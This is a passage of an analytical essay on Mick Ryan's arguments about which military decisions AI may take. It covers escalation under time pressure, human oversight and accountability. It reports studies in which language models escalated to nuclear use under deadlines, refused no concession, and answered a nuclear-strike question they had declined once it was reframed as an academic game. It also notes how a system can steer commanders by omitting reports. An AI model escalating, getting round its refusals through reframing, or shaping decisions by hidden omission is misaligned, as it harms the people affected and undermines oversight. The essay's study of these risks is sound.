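Haste makes automation bias worse. Horowitz and Kahn treat this as well established, and Lee and colleagues' participants gave time pressure as a reason for not thinking critically. This complicates Ryan's proposal, in his 2025 speech *Adaptation for a New Geopolitical Era*, to use AI to speed up and improve both adaptation and strategic decision-making. He can reply that faster software leaves people more time to think. If it saves the brigade 100 minutes of planning, the commander can spend 20 of them on the bridge and still attack early. But she has to resist the temptation, and perhaps an order, to use all 100 to attack sooner.

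At the strategic level, a lack of time could widen a war. Ryan comes close to this point in three statements, but in none of them does he explain how time pressure would turn a crisis into a war. He told Force India that the speed of hypersonic weapons would force armed forces to reconsider command and decision-making at the tactical and operational levels. In his CSIS commentary, he warned that leaders were losing warning and time to think. When the podcast's host asked him about the risks of AI in judgements about escalation, he replied instead that AI has no stake in the outcome, no empathy and no relatives who might suffer.

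Other writers on escalation often start from the American strategist Thomas Schelling's idea that a crisis is stable when neither side believes it must strike first. An essay in War on the Rocks applies this idea to AI and argues that greater speed and shortened decision-making create new routes to unintended nuclear escalation.

In a hypothetical case, a government receives a warning that missiles will hit its air bases in thirty minutes. Checking the warning takes fifteen minutes, which leaves fifteen to talk or to call the other side. If the missiles will arrive in ten minutes instead, the leaders must launch their aircraft before they know whether the attack is real, or risk losing them. Their rival knows this and fears an attack launched on a false alarm, so it has a reason to strike first. AI could also make the crisis safer by cutting the check to five minutes, which would leave the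 leaders five minutes to talk, provided they trusted the result.

Speed also makes it harder for each side to judge the other's intentions. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, summarises an argument by James Johnson that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signals on which nuclear deterrence depends. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that leaders in a crisis often need to slow events down until tempers cool. If the brigade hits the enemy's reserves across the border within five minutes of finding them, the enemy's government may mistake the strike for the start of an invasion, because it will not know that an officer ordered it to save two battalions.

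### Language models in simulated crises

Payne, a scholar at King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Each action had a score that the models could not see, with 450 for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and the maximum of 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

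GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, where its escalation peaked at a median of 175. In games with a deadline, the median peak was 900, and it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold every time. No model made a concession, even when losing.

That does not prove that time pressure causes escalation. Claude Sonnet 4's peak was about 850 with or without a deadline. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. The deadlines also limited the number of turns, not the time a model had to reason about each one, so GPT-5.2 was responding to a last chance to avoid defeat rather than to a lack of time to think.

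*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger test of single decisions, put multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy to eight models, five times each. The team came from CSIS, where Ryan is an adjunct fellow, and Scale AI, the maker of Donovan. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, although actual use stayed below 2%. They chose these options about three times as often when advising North Korea as when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in doctrine.

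The inconsistency matters more for a headquarters. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. The test reshuffled the options each time and used a setting that allows answers to vary. A headquarters could choose a setting that makes answers more consistent, but consistent answers can still be bad. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

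Language and framing also affect how models respond. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the final move in an invented crisis and varied only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several had refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, and answered only when the researcher presented it as a move in an academic game.

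None of these tests resembles a real headquarters, where a model would work with the staff's own documents and instructions, and lawyers, intelligence officers and a commander would review its answer before it became an order. Jensen and colleagues say their questions do not approximate real use, and they have no human answers for comparison. Payne cites an earlier US–China wargame in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts, but those models are now old. An experiment closer to Ryan's concern would ask officers to decide on the strike across the border, vary whether they had five minutes or two hours and whether they received a program's recommendation, and compare the orders they gave.

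## Which decisions Ryan would leave to humans, and whether that line can hold

Under the division Ryan described in 2025, guns that protect the brigade's headquarters from missiles may fire without human approval, while only people may decide to end the war. He did not say where the strike across the border falls between these two cases.

### From a forecast to a rule

The host of ChinaTalk read Ryan a 1976 passage in which the psychologist Norman Dixon wondered whether it might be better to scrap generals and leave the decisions of war to computers. Ryan answered that computers have long made short-term engagement decisions in air defence and in close-in weapons, the automatic guns that shoot down missiles seconds before impact. He expected this tactical role to keep growing. But he said that decisions about whether to go to war, its main direction and whether to end it "will remain human".

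On Technology and Security in early 2026, Ryan turned that forecast into a rule that humans must make the final big decisions on strategy and policy. He would let AI run wargames, offer options and diagnose problems, but never have any control over nuclear weapons.

Even diagnosing problems, which Ryan would allow computers to do, can be dangerous if the diagnosis is wrong. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) recounts how a Soviet early-warning computer wrongly reported an American missile launch in 1983, and how the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false and did not alert his superiors.

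### Stake and empathy

Ryan would leave some decisions to humans because a machine has no stake in the outcome, no relatives who might suffer, and no empathy. Each of these reasons could mean that a machine would make worse decisions, or that someone must be answerable for the decision. Good enough results from machines could refute the first claim, but not the second.

A personal stake in a decision gives other people leverage over whoever makes it. Voters, courts and enemies can all take something away from a president, but not from a program. Having a stake doesn't reliably improve the decision, though. Judges are supposed to step aside from cases in which they have one, and a president who expects to lose office after a defeat has a reason to prolong a war the country should end.

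The point about relatives is a stronger argument that machines would make worse decisions. A leader whose children live in the capital has a personal reason to avoid a nuclear exchange, and software does not. Engineers could instruct a program to value the capital's survival above everything else, but they would have to trust that the program would apply that instruction as intended.

Ryan concedes that some leaders seem to have no empathy, but says they have it at least in theory and may choose not to use it. But if a leader who never uses empathy is still allowed to decide on war, empathy can't be what qualifies a person to decide. A leader's authority comes from holding an office that others can take away, so this is again an argument about accountability. Ryan also predicts that AI will never have empathy, but he gives no support for this, and his argument doesn't depend on it.

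Accountability is Ryan's strongest argument for leaving some decisions to humans, but he did not make it central to his 2026 answer. Eight years earlier, in Defense One, he had listed responsibility for the actions of robots and algorithms among the strategic problems still to solve.

### What 81 years without nuclear war can prove

Ryan's other argument is that humans, for all their fragility and stupidity, have avoided a nuclear holocaust for 81 years. If the risk of nuclear war were a steady 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would be about 44%. At 5% a year, it would be less than 2%. The record is therefore good evidence against a very high annual risk, but it is consistent with a 1% risk, which would make nuclear war more likely than not over the next 81 years.

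The record reflects safeguards as well as human judgement. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, describes the safeguards that nuclear states built because a few people controlled overwhelming force. These safeguards authenticate orders with cryptography, limit how much of the force any one part of the system can reach, and may require more than one party to commit it. Lacey points to false alerts in the same history that brought the world close to nuclear war, but he also concludes that humans must make the decision to start a war.

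No machine has made these decisions in a real crisis, so the human record doesn't show that humans decide better than machines. It supports the more cautious argument that a machine could build a comparable record only by making such decisions in real crises, where one failure could be irreversible. A better model would score higher in simulations but would still have no record in real crises.

### Society's values and the soldier who refuses

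Earlier in the same podcast, Ryan argued that soldiers must understand and uphold the values of the society they serve, though he was talking about war in general, not AI. He said it is right to kill only as many people as necessary and that the just war tradition forbids deliberately killing civilians. He also said that an army that treats prisoners decently gives its own captured soldiers a better chance of survival. His other reasons were the country's reputation and the souls of its soldiers, because killing weighs on those who do it.

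Most of these reasons support rules of conduct, which could govern software too. Ryan told Force India that the same values should apply to people and machines. The point about souls could favour automation, since a machine that kills spares a soldier from having to kill. People with relatives and empathy still choose to do terrible things. Ryan's example is the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945, which killed 100,000 people in one night. He calls it repulsive to modern sensibilities, but the best of many awful choices.

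Torges gives the soldier's conscience a more practical role. Torges argues that an illegal order cannot cause a catastrophe in today's militaries, because officers and soldiers have to carry it out and are expected, in very narrow circumstances, to use their own judgement. If autonomous systems replace those people, a hacker or coup leader might need to take control of only one point at the top of the command structure. This is a problem for the line Ryan draws between human and machine decisions, because many of the people who might refuse are doing the tactical jobs he expects machines to take over. Designers could build the systems to refuse illegal orders, but Torges expects commanders to resist safeguards that limit their own power.

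### "Out of necessity"

Ryan's Defense One article opened with the Hague peace conference of 1899, which agreed to a five-year moratorium on attacks from the air. As he tells it, delegates declined to renew it in 1907, once countries had begun to see what aircraft could do. He thought it "highly probable" that robotics and AI would follow a similar path. He added that armies might hand over, "out of necessity", functions they no longer understood.

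In 2025, ChinaTalk's host suggested that if automated command gave one side an advantage, someone would use it. Ryan agreed, saying "for the most part we'd be crazy not to". But he pointed to the conventions on biological and chemical weapons as proof that states accept limits, which makes war about a 90% free-for-all.

Ryan, who had opened with a ban that lapsed in 2018, was relying on bans that survived in 2025. He weakened the second example almost at once by saying that Russia had executed prisoners and used chemical weapons in hundreds of recorded incidents, and that China might draw its own conclusions. He said it is an open question whether the limits will hold.

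Separating functions from decisions partly reconciles the statements. An army can let software sort 90 reports an hour without letting it choose the aims of the war. But the 2018 sentence is about functions that people can no longer comprehend. A cabinet can accept or reject advice that comes from such functions, but it will struggle to judge whether that advice is sound.

The pressure to automate is clearest at the front. In his 2026 paper for the Lowy Institute, Ryan reports that AI guidance raised the strike effectiveness of Ukraine's first-person-view drones from 30–50% to 80%. An army without it would need roughly 1.6 to 2.7 times as many drones for the same number of hits. He offers no comparable figure for an AI that chooses war aims, so his case that automation is necessary is much stronger for drones than for political decisions.

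### Between the battle and the war

Ryan told ChinaTalk that computers were "not there yet" on key decisions about strategy and operations, and that he would be deeply concerned if armies let computers make them. That seems to leave operational decisions to humans, but the questions he explicitly reserved for humans are all strategic. When the host asked about handing over operational decisions, Ryan listed only tactical planning aids and named no test that a system would have to pass.

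This gap matters because many small decisions can add up to a decision about the whole campaign. Suppose software shares out artillery shells among an army's sectors. Each night it moves 5% of the southern sector's remaining allocation to the north, where the targets are better. After ten nights the south has 60% of its original allocation and can no longer attack. Staff officers approved every transfer as routine supply, but together the transfers determined where the army would fight, and nobody chose to abandon the southern offensive.

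AI is already moving into this kind of work. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, describe an AI system that was assigned to build courses of action at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues for smaller staffs and says AI is cutting decision times from days to minutes. But during those days a staff might also notice what is happening to the south. INSS's *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, from the US National Defense University, argues that commanders are valuable partly because they can adjust the pace, while systems built for speed may fall into cycles of action and reaction with the enemy's systems. Ryan's preference for tempo over speed supports the same conclusion, and would give him a reason to keep a human in charge of the campaign as well as the war.

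### Why a tactical limit may leak

James Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, doubts that dividing decisions between humans and AI by level can work. He argues that restricting AI to tactical tasks will do little to contain its strategic effects, because tactical decisions have strategic effects. An automatic air defence system that shoots down a neutral country's airliner has made the kind of engagement decision Ryan accepts, and may have brought another country into the war.

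Johnson also doubts the usual division of labour in which a machine predicts and a person judges. He cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who points out that a system has power over people if it chooses what they see without disclosing what it left out. If the brigade's program shows the enemy's reserves across the border and omits a report that they are withdrawing, the commander still makes the decision, but the omission strongly influences it.

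Better information can also disturb the chain of command. A general who can watch a brigade's drone video may start directing its companies from afar. Junior officers then get less practice at making the decisions they will have to make alone when jamming cuts the link. Johnson concludes that AI makes human judgement more important at every level, because someone has to notice when a system's data no longer match the war and decide when to change the system's goals.

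Ryan's description of AI is dated because he was writing about narrow systems, which he called static and isolated. Current models can work on unfamiliar problems that those systems couldn't handle. But his argument about people doesn't depend on the software being weak, and it may apply more strongly to a persuasive model.

### Giving intent to machines

Benjamin Jensen, a scholar at CSIS and the Marine Corps University, and Jake Kwon, a US Army major general, start from mission command, in which a commander states the purpose of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. In *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, Jensen and Kwon (2025) imagine an infantry company in 2028 where mission command has become "a fusion of human and machine judgment". Algorithms propose places to fight the enemy, and platoon leaders refine the proposals and give the orders.

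Jensen and Kwon think a soldier could eventually give a swarm of drones an objective, its purpose and its limits, and the swarm would report how likely it was to succeed. The swarm would need to share the soldier's points of reference. Officers learn these through map exercises, wargames and shared experience, so Jensen and Kwon want the army to record such exercises as data for its machines.

This fits the tactical side of Ryan's line well, and gives him a way he currently lacks to describe what a machine may do without listing every decision. But mission command also relies on subordinates who answer for how they used their freedom. If the swarm misreads its instructions, the soldier who gave them will have to answer for a choice that somebody else's software made.

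Lacey, who teaches at the Marine Corps War College, applies the same idea to a whole war. A human is "in the loop" when a system waits for approval, and "on the loop" when the human supervises and can intervene. Lacey argues that once both sides have artificial general intelligence, a country that insists on either will lose, because combat will move faster than people can think and each pause will help the enemy. In his scenario, if a swarm of 10,000 drones loses 1,000 at its first target, software agents reassign the rest. If losses in the Taiwan Strait become very heavy, higher-level agents might abandon operations there.

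That last choice looks very much like the main direction of a war, which Ryan reserves for people. Lacey's safeguard is the commander's intent, a plan that may run to tens of thousands of pages. It would have to include the moral limits that earlier plans left to human commanders. Lacey also wants forces to defend themselves without authorisation if an enemy attacks. Software would then have to decide whether the enemy had attacked, as Petrov once had to.

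A last order is a problem because governments change their aims during wars. Suppose that three hours into the war, the enemy offers to withdraw if the attacks stop. If the plan doesn't cover the offer, somebody must be able to halt the machines, and that person is on the loop. Lacey leaves some room for this. He insists on full automation only for the decisive early engagements, admits that the systems may be brittle, and expects a slower war on the ground if the loser refuses to give up.

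### Where they really disagree

Whether the line can hold depends largely on whether human review causes a decisive delay. It does in missile defence and some cyber operations, where the exchange may be over before a person has read the alert. Elsewhere the delay may be small. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour needs 20 minutes to cover 50 kilometres, and a 30-second review adds 2.5% to that time.

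The number of decisions may be a bigger problem than the delay to each one. The Cove's *90 second war* puts the American attack on Iran in 2026 at about 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, which left under 48 seconds of possible human review per target. That figure assumes the reviews happen one after another, and twenty people working in parallel would have had up to 16 minutes per target. An army can therefore gain a good deal of review time by paying for more trained reviewers.

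Speed did not decide that war either. Lacey credits AI with making it possible to plan and execute more than 13,000 strikes in 38 days, but Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, judges that even AI-aided air power failed strategically. His judgment supports Ryan's point that the will to resist can outlast a fast campaign. The war is a weaker test of Lacey's forecast, which is about a war in which both sides operate at machine speed.

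People also disagree about whether fast approval is real control. Lacey cites reports that Israeli commanders early in the Gaza war had only 20 seconds to decide on targets from the Lavender system. Oliverio (2026) reported that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate. The degree of human oversight in Iran remains unclear, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI.

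An army could test its reviewers by adding known false targets to training exercises and counting how many they reject. Extra reviewers would help less if they all consulted the same model, because they might all miss what it misses, a danger that Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call algorithmic monoculture. The test results matter for Ryan's best argument, which concerns answerability, because a colonel who signs for 900 targets she had no chance to examine will take the blame for decisions she did not control, and holding her answerable will not protect anyone.

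The remaining dispute is whether rivals will observe limits. Ryan compares these limits with those on chemical weapons, which Russia has breached. Limits on AI would also be harder to verify, because inspectors can look for traces of a chemical, but outsiders can't tell whether an officer took an hour or a second to approve a decision. His nuclear rule has more support, since the United States and China stated jointly in 2024 that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, though neither can easily verify the other's compliance.

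But a limit can sometimes hold without a rival's agreement. A government that spends two days deciding whether to accept a ceasefire may lose little even if its enemy uses software to decide in two minutes, whereas a general who spends two days moving reserves might lose the campaign. Competitive pressure is therefore likely to erode Ryan's limit at the operational level long before it affects the decision to end a war.

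### Which reasons survive better AI

Ryan made his "not there yet" comment in 2025, and much more capable models have appeared since. Any objection based on what computers cannot do may become outdated as they improve. But he also said he didn't know whether "we want to go there", and better performance would not resolve that question.

For some decisions, people can agree on what a better result is. If software repeatedly gets shells to the right guns faster and with fewer errors than people do, the case for a human doing the job becomes weak. There is no agreed standard for deciding when to end a war, because citizens disagree about how many lives a province is worth. Even if a model accurately forecast the deaths and the final border, it would have no authority to decide whether the territory was worth the lives. Ryan's demand for a human decision is strongest in such cases, as long as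 leaders understand the advice and have time to reject it.
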